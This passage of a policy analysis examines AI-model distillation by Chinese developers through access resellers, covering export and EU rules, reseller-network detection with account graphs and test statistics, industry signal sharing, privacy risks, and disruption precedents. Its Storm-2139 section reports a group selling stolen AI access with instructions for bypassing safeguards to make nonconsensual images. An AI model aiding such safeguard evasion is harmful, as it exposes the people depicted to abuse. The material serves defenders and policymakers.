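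Models and methods that are already public are exempt. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Whether models published later would be exempt is less clear. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may mean that the ministries are considering whether publishing weights is an export. If they decided it was, China could slow the release of the open models that currently make stolen ones less valuable.

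### The European security duty

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to secure their models but does not restrict where they send them. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese figure. Providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and must report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions guarding against accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

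This is the most direct legal duty to prevent weights from leaking, and it applies to American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU. But "adequate" is vague, and the duty falls on the provider rather than its host or contractor, so the provider has to pass the requirements on to them by contract to meet it. The article doesn't require providers to stop distillation.

### A Singapore reseller with a Chinese parent

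Suppose a company in Shenzhen wholly owns a reseller in Singapore. The reseller buys access to an American model that runs on chips in Virginia, and sells that access to about a thousand customers. One of them is the parent company, which uses the model's answers to train a competing model.

The remote-computing rule doesn't apply, because the chips in Virginia have never left the United States. The weights haven't moved either, and on BIS's traditional view, sending the model's answers to Singapore doesn't export the model. The American developer can close the account for breach of contract, but the chip rules don't require it to ask who owns the reseller. The reseller knows most about the customers, but these rules don't require it to identify them if it sells only answers.

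The position changes as soon as chips, weights or Chinese technology cross a border:

| Change to the example | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| The developer serves the reseller from a datacentre in Malaysia | The chip supplier, and later the datacentre's owner or operator | Check the customers, and get a licence if Chinese companies receive more than 12 million TPP |
| The reseller buys advanced chips for its own datacentre in Singapore | The chip exporter | Get a licence, because the parent is in China |
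| The developer sends the reseller a copy of the weights | The developer, and the reseller if it passes them on | Check the user and the use; no listed control on weights remains |
| BIS sends the developer a letter like the one of 12 June | The developer | Get a licence before giving foreigners access, unless a court overturns the letter |
| The parent licenses its own large model to the reseller | The parent | Register the export in China if the draft catalogue covers the model, and get a licence if the draft becomes law |

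Even the Malaysian version might not need a licence. Alibaba's alleged campaign, the largest that Anthropic has reported, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each exchange contained 9,000 to 25,000 tokens, as in the estimate for the February campaigns, and one chip could process 1,000 tokens a second, the campaign would have kept about 310 to 870 chips busy. It could therefore fall on either side of the licensing threshold of about 750 chips, and a smaller campaign would almost certainly fall below it.

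Adding the parent to the Entity List would require American companies to get a licence before sending it goods, software or technology, and the same would apply to the reseller if the Affiliates Rule were in force. But if access to a model isn't an export, the listing wouldn't oblige the developer to close the reseller's account. Financial sanctions that forbid all dealings with a company would oblige it to, since they cover services too. They would also stop the reseller's other customers from using the model through it, including those who only wanted to translate documents.

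## Identifying a supply network from its traces

Before a developer can refuse service to a reseller, or a government can blacklist it, investigators have to find out which accounts the reseller controls. They usually start with one suspicious account, look for others that share something unusual with it, and then try to establish who runs the group. Each step can wrongly include people who have nothing to do with the network.

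### Four classes of signal

CNAS looks for four kinds of evidence in distillation cases: prompt, identity, network and behavioural signals. Prompt signals include the model's answers as well as the requests. For example, thousands of requests for worked solutions in one fixed format look more like someone making training data than like homework. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, warns that all the distillation methods it lists also have benign uses. A bank testing its own chatbot, for instance, may ask a stronger model to grade thousands of answers.

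Identity signals include the account's API key, email address, payment card, billing address and age, and any sign that the user doesn't own the credentials. Network signals include whether the request's internet address belongs to a home or a business and whether it fits the account's registered location. Behavioural signals, such as the same prompt template in many accounts or a quick move to a newly released model, appear over time.

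A skilled reseller can disguise everything except the prompts. It sends traffic through servers that CNAS considers impractical to block, because honest businesses use the same ones and resellers replace them faster than anyone can update a blacklist.

| Party | What it sees | What it hides from the developer | What it could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All four classes, for direct customers | Does not apply | Account details, network addresses, patterns of use, hashed prompts |
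| Cloud provider | All four classes, for the models it serves | Often all four, partly because of privacy promises | The same, as far as those promises allow |
| Commercial routing service | Which customer sent each request, and from where | Identity and network origin; it also splits up the volume | The customer behind a suspicious request |
| User with self-hosted routing software | Only its own requests | Little, unless it adds a reseller's accounts or an anonymising network | Nothing useful, because the user is the suspect |
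| Access reseller | Anything from all four classes to very little | Identity, network origin and behaviour | Customer records, but probably only under legal pressure |

### From one account to a network

A single account can serve a whole network of users. Anthropic found an account that someone had used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account had been created with a random email address shortly before it was used, and its operator had logged in through proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. It belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An investigator who attributed all of this activity to one person would have formed a misleading picture of that person.

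Investigators can record such links as a graph, in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share something. Suppose a provider bans account A for sending clear extraction prompts and then finds four others:

| Account | Payment card | Network address | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 | Address X | Active day and night until the ban |
| B | Card 1 | Address Y | Starts within 2 minutes of A's ban |
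| C | Card 2 | Address Y | Starts within 2 minutes of A's ban |
| D | Card 3 | Address Y | Canadian office hours |
| E | Card 3 | Address Z | Canadian office hours |

Accounts A and B share a card; B, C and D share an address; and D and E share another card. These links connect all five accounts, so a provider that automatically banned connected groups would ban them all.

But suppose address Y belongs to a commercial virtual private network (VPN), a service that passes its customers' traffic through shared servers, and that 4,000 of the provider's customers use it. The address then links nearly 8 million pairs of accounts, so sharing it is very weak evidence that any two are connected. D has only the VPN in common with B and C, and E has nothing in common with them. D and E probably belong to a small Canadian business. B remains a strong suspect because few unrelated customers share a payment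 card.

C is harder to judge. If each VPN customer starts two sessions a day at random times, about 11 of the 4,000 will start one in any given 2 minutes. C's timing could easily be a coincidence, so the provider should wait for more evidence. If C also becomes active within 2 minutes of two later bans, the chance that any unrelated VPN customer would match all three times is only about 1 in 12,000. The provider should also ignore timing on the day it releases a new model, when thousands of honest customers switch at once.

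Many kinds of shared infrastructure can link innocent customers. A university may send all its students' traffic through a few addresses, and an agency may open accounts for dozens of clients with one card. Most of the accounts that Anthropic says Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where many honest customers are also based. If a reseller uses stolen credentials, the registered owner of the account is a victim.

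Shared accounts also reveal more about the reseller than about its customers. Anthropic says Alibaba first used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through household connections. Its second pool of accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator could wrongly conclude from the graph that the three companies were working together. To separate their requests, the investigator has to look within each account for different templates, tasks or working hours.

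### Combining tests

A graph helps to expand an investigation, but the provider first needs a way to choose the accounts it starts from. The earlier example had 1 million accounts, of which 1,000 belonged to distillers, and a test that caught 95% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent. The provider can run a second test of the same quality on the accounts that failed the first:

| Stage | Guilty accounts | Innocent accounts | Share guilty |
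|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by one test | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Flagged by both, if the tests are independent | About 900 | About 100 | 90% |
| Flagged by both, if 20% of the innocent accounts that failed the first test also fail the second | About 900 | About 2,000 | 31% |

Each positive result from an independent test multiplies the odds of guilt by 95, the 95% detection rate divided by the 1% false-alarm rate. The first positive raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:10.5, and the second raises them to about 9:1. However, requiring two positives misses the nearly 100 guilty accounts that pass at least one of the tests.

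The last row is more realistic because one innocent activity often causes several signals. A university team that compares models may fail a prompt test because its requests are so alike, and a behavioural test because it sends them in large bursts. A traveller who uses a VPN may have a foreign address and a foreign payment card for the same reason. Both tests may also miss the same guilty account, such as a reseller that mixes its traffic carefully.

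A provider can check whether two tests are independent by running both on customers it has already verified. If customers who fail one test are much more likely than the others to fail the second, the provider shouldn't multiply the odds from the two tests. It is better off combining signals with different causes, such as an extraction template and a payment card reported stolen. At 9-to-1 odds, about 100 of every 1,000 flagged customers would still be innocent, so a person should look at each account before the provider closes it.

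### Evidence from outside the provider

Researchers without account logs can look for the reseller's servers. Internet-wide scanning services connect to public addresses and record the responses, and many programs have recognisable login pages. CNAS used one such service, Shodan, to look for two open-source programs that Chinese resellers commonly use to share out API keys and bill customers. It found disproportionately many copies in Hong Kong and Singapore.

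Both cities have large datacentres, so a simple count would find almost any program there. CNAS therefore compared the two programs with similar open-source tools, which makes its result more convincing. But a company can run the same software lawfully to manage its employees' access, and the scan doesn't show who uses a server or pays for it. Scans also miss servers that don't respond to unsolicited connections. CNAS reports that a US House committee found that major resellers' traffic ran over networks owned by China Telecom and China Unicom. These carriers serve so many people that using the same one barely links two resellers.

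Storefronts reveal prices, customer reviews and sometimes payment details that connect one shop to another. A provider can also buy access from a suspected reseller, send a unique phrase through it and search its own logs for the account that sent the phrase. This links the shop directly to an account, which a scan can't do. The provider should take legal advice first, because the purchase may pay a criminal for stolen access.

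Advertisements and forum posts are weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that the security company Bitsight tracked thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. One seller of a hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys claimed 1,072 findings on 199 scanned computers, but Bitsight couldn't verify these figures, which came from the seller's own dashboard. AI-related discussion grew 45% while mentions of ransomware fell 49%, but part of that fall was probably due to criminals moving to closed channels. Post counts only measure what people discuss in places researchers can read, which may be quite different from what they sell.

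A decoy service, or honeypot, draws suspects to the investigator. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a server that looked like an unprotected AI model. It received more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most came from people or programs looking for models to use, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed configuration files. One group sent its complete working instructions, with about 74 tool definitions, because it expected a real model to carry them out. A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a command that would have installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Symantec captured both requests without running them.

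The 127,000 requests are not a count of criminals, and some may not be criminal at all, because security researchers also scan the internet. The decoy also mainly attracted people looking for free computing, so it provides little evidence about companies that buy access for distillation. A decoy API key could be more precise. If a provider leaves a realistic key where only an intruder would find it, false alarms should be very rare, because honest customers have almost no reason to use it.

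Company registers can show that two resellers have the same director, telephone number or owner. These matches need the same caution as matching network addresses, because one registration agent may provide an office address for thousands of unrelated companies. Trade records are of little use against access resellers, because no goods cross a border. They are more useful for finding a datacentre that might run stolen weights, although a front company can misdescribe the goods or name a false buyer.

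A whistleblower at the accused developer may know things that request logs don't show, such as which training run used the collected answers and who approved it. The whistleblower may also have a grudge or know only part of the story. Investigators should therefore look for a detail they can check independently, such as the date of a training run or the name of a dataset, and should not publish anything that identifies the source.

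### Traces of a trade in weights or know-how

A buyer who runs stolen weights on private machines sends no requests to the developer, so the developer's account logs will not show this activity. Investigators have to look elsewhere for evidence that someone removed, sold or used the file.

Removing the weights may leave a record in the access and transfer logs of the developer or its host. A sale may leave messages, payments or an offer that someone can test. If a seller provides a small sample of the weights, the developer can compare it with the original. A block of 1,000 consecutive weights would almost never match exactly by chance, and it is far too small to run as a model. The developer should still check that the sample doesn't come from an older model whose weights are public.

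A buyer might reveal itself by offering a model that it doesn't seem able to have built. If a company with no known training cluster starts offering frontier performance, investigators have reason to ask where the model came from. The innocent explanations are that the company adapted a public model, rented computing under another company's name, or forwards requests to someone else's model. Model fingerprints can help investigators decide between these explanations.

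One matched file would prove a leak, but not that anyone traded the file. Payments from several buyers to the same broker would be stronger evidence of a trade, as would two unrelated organisations holding copies with the same recipient's mark. However, an intruder could have given those copies away.

Know-how leaves fewer traces than weights. An undeclared second job or an unexplained payment is a better reason to investigate than a move to a competitor, which engineers often make. A developer can vary harmless details in the instructions it gives each supplier, such as the choice and order of examples, so that a copied document can be traced to the supplier that received it. This won't work if someone explains the method from memory.

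### Sharing signals between companies

A campaign can stay below every provider's alert threshold by splitting its requests among them. Suppose three providers each investigate any prompt template that appears in more than 100,000 requests a day. A campaign that sends 240,000 requests a day from one template can split them equally, so each provider receives 80,000. If the providers compared templates, they would easily find the campaign.

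CNAS suggests that members add hashes of suspicious prompts and other indicators to a shared database and look for matches, much as the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism does with terrorist content. A hash is a short code computed from data. The same data always gives the same code, but nobody can turn the code directly back into the data. Unlike a terrorist video, a prompt template may be harmless when someone else uses it, so a match justifies a closer look at the accounts but is not enough reason to close them.

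Changing one word of a prompt completely changes its ordinary hash, so members would have to hash only the fixed part of a template or use a method that gives similar texts similar codes. Hashing also gives poor protection to anything easy to guess. The older internet address system, still in common use, has about 4.3 billion possible addresses. A computer that tries a billion a second can hash them all in less than 5 seconds and then identify every address in the database. Adding a secret key to the calculation would stop outsiders from doing this, but not members who know the key.

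The companies already share some information. Frontier Model Forum members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three developers were using the forum to detect distillation. But the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

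Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Companies that exchange a list of suspicious addresses should face little risk, but an agreement to refuse a particular routing service could look like a boycott. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added legal protection the following year. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful template for sharing information about AI threats, but a weaker one for agreements about when to release a model.

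In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed similar protection for AI. According to the summary in the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information about theft and distillation by foreign adversaries, but would have to prove good faith if sued. They would also have to notify the Justice Department in writing before "any coordinated action". Just Security, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, describes the notice as a condition for coordinated delays. The difference matters because requiring notice before every exchange of indicators would make rapid sharing impossible.

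Many antitrust specialists think an exemption is unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities, which are harder to justify than sharing indicators. Most panelists still opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. Guidance would be a sensible first step for sharing indicators, since the agencies could issue it without Congress, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions one that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress.

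The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, restricts what service providers may disclose about their customers. One exception lets a provider disclose content to protect its own rights or property, but it is unclear whether this covers giving a customer's prompts to a competitor. Providers may generally give records other than content to private companies, but not to the government. CNAS treats hashed prompts as such records and wants official guidance to confirm this. Guidance can explain the law's exceptions but can't expand them, and a court might treat a hash as content because it is derived from the content of a message.

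Cloud companies' privacy promises are another obstacle. A developer could respect Amazon's promises by giving Amazon a detection program to run on its own systems. Amazon would then investigate any account the program flagged, without sharing the prompts with the developer.

Companies outside the forum leave further gaps. Just Security notes that the forum's members don't include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any start-ups. CNAS wants the forum to admit SpaceXAI, and also to admit American routing services for work on distillation. Each new member could close a gap, but it could also leak the indicators, which would let resellers see which of their accounts are under suspicion. CNAS's proposal to give smaller companies public advice instead of access to the live database seems a reasonable compromise.

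### The case for privacy

Investigations can expose private information about many people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says Chinese developers passed their customers' conversations to Claude. In one, a user had uploaded surveillance records about a tracked individual. In another, an IT operator had exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic cites these as evidence that the developers treated their customers carelessly, but they also show how much a provider's investigators can read about people who never chose to use its service.

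Detecting patterns that span months requires keeping records for that long, which gives thieves and governments more data to steal or seize. The harm is greatest for people with a good reason to hide. A journalist in a country that blocks a model may use a VPN, a disposable email address and somebody else's payment card. That account looks very much like a reseller's to an investigator.

Sharing can also spread one provider's mistakes to the others. If five providers each wrongly flag 1% of honest customers, and their errors are independent, about 4.9% of honest customers who use all five will be flagged by at least one. If the providers automatically acted on each other's flags, about 49,000 of 999,000 such customers could lose access to all five services, even though no provider had examined all the evidence.

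CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users from the exchange. This is a good rule, but investigators often don't know who is legitimate until they finish investigating. It would be safer to share prompt templates and server addresses first, and names or payment details only after a member has confirmed the abuse. Each entry should expire after a few weeks unless someone renews it, because a reseller's address may be reassigned to a family within a month. A provider that receives a flag should also find evidence in its own records before acting, and let the customer appeal to a person.

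## Breaking up supply networks

Once investigators know which accounts, people and companies make up a network, the choice of which to act against depends mostly on how quickly the network can replace each one. A reseller can open new accounts within hours of a ban, but losing an experienced engineer may delay a project for a year.

### How fast a network recovers

If a part of the network lasts U days before defenders remove it and takes R days to replace, the network lacks that part for R ÷ (U + R) of the time. A reseller whose accounts last 10 days and take 4 hours to replace is without them for less than 2% of the time. A storefront that lasts 180 days and takes 45 to rebuild is closed for 20% of the time. If defenders removed each new storefront after 15 days, it would be closed for 75% of the time. Removing replacements quickly can therefore matter as much as choosing the right target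 initially.

The best measurements are of a group in Vietnam that Microsoft calls Storm-1152, which sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts and ways to get around CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out automated programs. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services*, the group created about 1 million accounts a week until Microsoft seized its websites in December 2023. It announced a new site on 29 January 2024, and Microsoft seized that one in July. In the roughly 30 weeks between the seizures, the group created about 1 million accounts, or some 33,000 a week, a fall of about 97%.

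The group had a new storefront in less than two months, but a Microsoft investigator told the court that it had far fewer customers than the old one. Buyers may have lost confidence in the sellers, or Microsoft may have become better at blocking the accounts. The effect on the whole market was probably smaller. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%, a figure that probably includes accounts made by other groups.

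| Part removed | Time to replace it | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Hours | Honest customers lose access if the provider flags them by mistake |
| Storefront | Weeks | Little, unless lawful sites share the same address or server |
| Payment channel | Days to months | Cautious banks may drop lawful businesses too |
| Skilled broker or engineer | Months to years | Little after a fair trial, but a lot if suspicion spreads to colleagues |
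| Rented computing cluster | Days to months, depending on who has spare capacity | Other tenants may lose service |
| Cluster the network owns | A year or more | Lawful users of the same site lose service |

The times for accounts and storefronts come from reported cases, while the others are rough estimates. A company that rents its computing can move to another host much faster than anyone can build a datacentre, so large clusters may be a weaker target than they appear. Brokers are hard to replace when both a supplier with access and a buyer with money know and trust them, but much easier to replace when they only forward messages.

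### The Khan network

The main precedent for breaking up a network that sold dangerous technology is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose nuclear weapons network began with a leak of know-how through a contractor. In the early 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Urenco used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to raise the share of the lighter uranium atoms that reactors and bombs use. Khan took centrifuge designs and details of the firms that made the parts back to Pakistan, where he came to run the enrichment programme.

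Pakistan needed foreign parts, so A. Q. Khan bought them from European engineers and traders. A 2005 thesis by Christopher Clary found that the later export network grew out of this state procurement network, according to a summary by FAS, an American science policy group. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that Khan traded in key nuclear weapons capabilities for more than two decades with the help of associates on four continents. He sold technology and information to Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to a summary of Albright's 2005 interview on the radio programme Fresh Air.

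Libya placed the most ambitious order, for a complete enrichment plant with about 10,000 centrifuges. A factory in Malaysia made precision centrifuge parts for the plant under the supervision of Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer. Its owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A South African workshop built the pipework that feeds gas into the centrifuges and removes it, and Turkish firms supplied motors and electronics. Khan's associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir ran front companies in Dubai, the main transshipment point. The network also sold Libya the plans for a nuclear warhead.

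Drawing on interviews by the journalist Steve Coll, Perkovich (2006) concluded in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* that most of the network's central figures were prosperous Western businesspeople and engineers driven mainly by greed. They took advantage of gaps in export law and of parts that also had civilian uses. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, told Coll that he realised two years into the work that the customers must be in the Middle East. But he was close to retirement and feared that he would lose his job and part of his pension if he reported the project. A safe way to report and some protection against losing his income might have exposed the South African workshop earlier. Both would also help an engineer at a cloud company who notices a suspicious customer.

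American and British intelligence followed the network for years before acting. According to the Arms Control Association, the Tinner family is suspected of having helped the CIA shut the network down. In October 2003 the two governments had the German-owned ship BBC China diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts that had come from Malaysia through Dubai. They missed one container, which reached Libya the following March, and the Libyans reported it.

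Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons programmes. In December 2003 it announced that it would give them up, and it handed over equipment and documents that helped investigators identify suppliers. Libya's cooperation may have been more useful than the cargo. Khan then took full responsibility in a televised confession, as The Dispatch (2021) recounts. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and Pakistan refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, question him. Khan later said that he had not confessed of his own free will.

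The network may have survived the seizure. A 2007 hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, published as *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart*, examined whether it was "out of business or under new management". According to the Independent Institute, a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that some of Khan's associates appeared to have escaped the police and could resume their activities after lying low.

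In May 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which states voluntarily cooperate to stop and search suspicious shipments using their existing laws. Officials have disagreed about whether the BBC China operation was part of it, but the initiative gave governments contacts and practice for later searches. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is binding and requires every state to outlaw the trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and to control exports, transit, transshipment, brokering and finance. This made it harder for a supplier to claim that its part of the business was legal where it worked, though enforcement still depends on each government.

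### When the goods are files

Seizing a file, unlike seizing a centrifuge, leaves other copies in use. Investigators of the Khan network faced this problem. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized encrypted files from the Tinners that contained designs for smaller and more sophisticated nuclear weapons than the one found in Libya. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright 2008) quotes a senior IAEA official who doubted that the Tinners were the only holders. Copies were reportedly also on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*.

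In 2007 the Swiss government had most of the evidence in the case destroyed, supposedly to stop sensitive information from spreading. The Institute for Science and International Security counted about 500 gigabytes in some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. That is half the size of the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples. But other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA had already received some of the material, and the search missed important records. A government that couldn't find every copy in its own offices has little chance of finding every copy of a leaked model.

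Someone who buys a nuclear weapon design still has years of visible work to do, including obtaining uranium, building a plant and making the device. Someone who holds a stolen model needs a few racks of accelerators to run it, and may already own them. The Khan case is therefore a better guide to stopping chip shipments and finding brokers than to recovering weights.

The sale of stolen software exploits is a closer comparison. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a device or program. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams stole such tools from Trenchant, the division of the American contractor L3Harris where he was general manager, and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Williams pleaded guilty to selling eight exploit components, and the broker claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025). He expected up to $4 million in cryptocurrency,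 and his employer lost an estimated $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison (Help Net Security, 2026).

The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner and several others on the same day. The Treasury said the broker had sold Williams's tools to at least one unauthorised user, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. By then the prosecution had removed the supplier but could not recover the files. Software companies can make a stolen exploit useless by fixing the flaw it relies on, but nobody can patch a stolen model remotely. The case shows that an insider, a broker and a foreign buyer can find one another to trade this kind of digital secret. This makes a trade in model weights more plausible, but isn't evidence that one exists.

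Smuggled chips, like centrifuges, are physical goods, so each one that officials seize leaves the buyer with less computing power, though the buyer may still be able to rent some elsewhere. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 accelerators. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300. Prosecutors said that members of the wider network bought chips through intermediaries, gave false information about the customers and replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a fictitious company. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

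### Microsoft's action against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is the most direct precedent because it resold access to AI models. Its members collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and sold the access with instructions for bypassing the safeguards. Users made sexual images of celebrities without the celebrities' consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the participants into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users.

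In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* reports that Microsoft filed under seal, so the defendants had no warning, and that the court unsealed the case in mid-January. The judge issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the service.

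In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses them of computer fraud, bypassing copyright protections, trademark violations, racketeering and two offences under Virginia law. Microsoft argued that a Virginia court could hear the case partly because companies in the state run the .org and .net address systems that the defendants' sites relied on. To avoid complicating a possible criminal case, Microsoft dropped its claims against a defendant in Illinois but kept the right to sue again.

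The seizure also caused conflict within the group. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers online. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame others. Such accusations can give investigators new leads, but they need checking because guilty people have a motive to blame someone else.

Microsoft says the action cut off the group's revenue. That is plausible, but Microsoft has not published before-and-after figures for the group's sales or stolen credentials, although it did so for Storm-1152's accounts. Its later summary mentions the seized domains but no judgment or arrest. The lawsuit clearly disrupted one service and identified some of the people behind it. It is unknown whether the customers stopped or went to another reseller.

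### What each measure can remove

Account bans are quick and don't require going to court. They work best when the provider closes a whole group of linked accounts at once, because closing them one by one may only show the reseller which ones the provider has detected. Since resellers can build bans into their prices, the cost of getting a working replacement is a better measure of success than the number of accounts closed. If that cost rises from $5 to $50 and an account still lasts 10 days, the reseller has to recover $5 a day per account instead of 50 cents.

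Civil suits are slower, but companies can use them to seize websites without a foreign government's help, as long as an American company controls the address or server. Defendants abroad may ignore the case. In the Storm-1152 suit, they set up a new marketplace in breach of the first injunction, according to Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024). A standing order that covers replacement sites is therefore worth seeking from the start. In a case against a Chinese state-linked hacking group, a court monitor oversaw such an order until June 2025, so Microsoft could remove new infrastructure quickly. These orders need independent supervision because the company could seize the wrong website without a fresh hearing to catch the mistake.

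Prosecutions can remove the people who are hardest to replace. They can also follow a civil case. In November 2024, Microsoft seized 240 domains from a group that sold phishing kits, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. But prosecutions require a government willing to make arrests. CNAS wants American agencies to send formal requests for evidence to the places where resellers operate and to help local police act. This is slow, but it is more likely to work against people who use stolen credentials, a crime in most countries, than against people who share a subscription in breach of its terms.

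Sanctions can reach people who will never be tried in court, and they work well against a business that needs dollars or American suppliers. Operation Zero's owner had set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around earlier US sanctions on Russian bank accounts, so the new sanctions may lead the owner to set up another company instead of ending the trade. CNAS therefore recommends telling American providers to check new intermediaries that share staff, payment channels or infrastructure with a blacklisted one. A match should be treated as cautiously as the links between accounts.

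CNAS also proposes an order that would stop American companies from supplying computing or model access to named foreign developers. The developers would face full financial sanctions only if they continued, but intermediaries would face those sanctions immediately. Starting with the narrower ban makes sense for a large developer, because full sanctions would also hurt customers and suppliers who have nothing to do with distillation. Applying full sanctions immediately to every reseller makes less sense, because a small reseller may have been negligent or unwitting. A warning with a deadline would let it improve its checks before facing sanctions.

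Diplomatic pressure works mainly when the other government wants something in return, as Libya did. Pakistan protected Khan even after his confession. China's officials regard distillation as a standard technique, so demanding that China end it altogether will probably fail. The United States could ask for something narrower, such as action against people who sell stolen keys, because their victims may include Chinese companies too.

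### Displacement to other suppliers

Even a successful operation may send customers elsewhere. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a service that abused code signing, the process that marks software as coming from a verified source. When Microsoft disrupted the service, its operators tried to move their customers to another signing service. Distillers similarly switched to Gemini.

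A provider can easily mistake displacement, where unauthorised use moves to another company, for success. If unauthorised exchanges fall from 100 million to 20 million at one company but rise by 50 million at another, the first company sees a drop of 80 million, but the combined total falls by only 30 million. Providers need to compare figures for the same period, ideally including those from the least protected company. Displacement still helps somewhat if the new supplier costs more or offers a weaker model.

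Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to restrictions. A control that works this year may therefore be weaker in five years, partly because it pushed developers to switch to domestic chips.

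### Have Chinese developers slowed down?

The most direct evidence of an effect comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, two of whom said that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not yet done so. One of the two said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new American computing rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

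Moonshot forecasts that the usual six months between its major releases will stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The new rule, in force since 19 November, may not cut off all access, because datacentres can still apply for licences.

The rule probably also wasn't the main cause of Zhipu's missed target, because it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay. But hosts may have cut back earlier in anticipation, and older chip restrictions were already limiting Chinese developers. The model's size may also have contributed. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released that month. Companies often miss dates on projects much larger than their last one.

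Chan suggests separating the causes by the stage of training they affect. Safeguards against distillation should first affect post-training, the later stage that refines an existing model, while a shortage of computing power should do more damage to the initial training of a new one. By that reasoning, the release of GLM-5.4 and the delay to GLM-5.5 look more like a computing problem, the opposite of what Reuters' source emphasised. But one pair of releases can't settle the matter, and GLM-5.4 might have been better, or come out sooner, with more distilled data.

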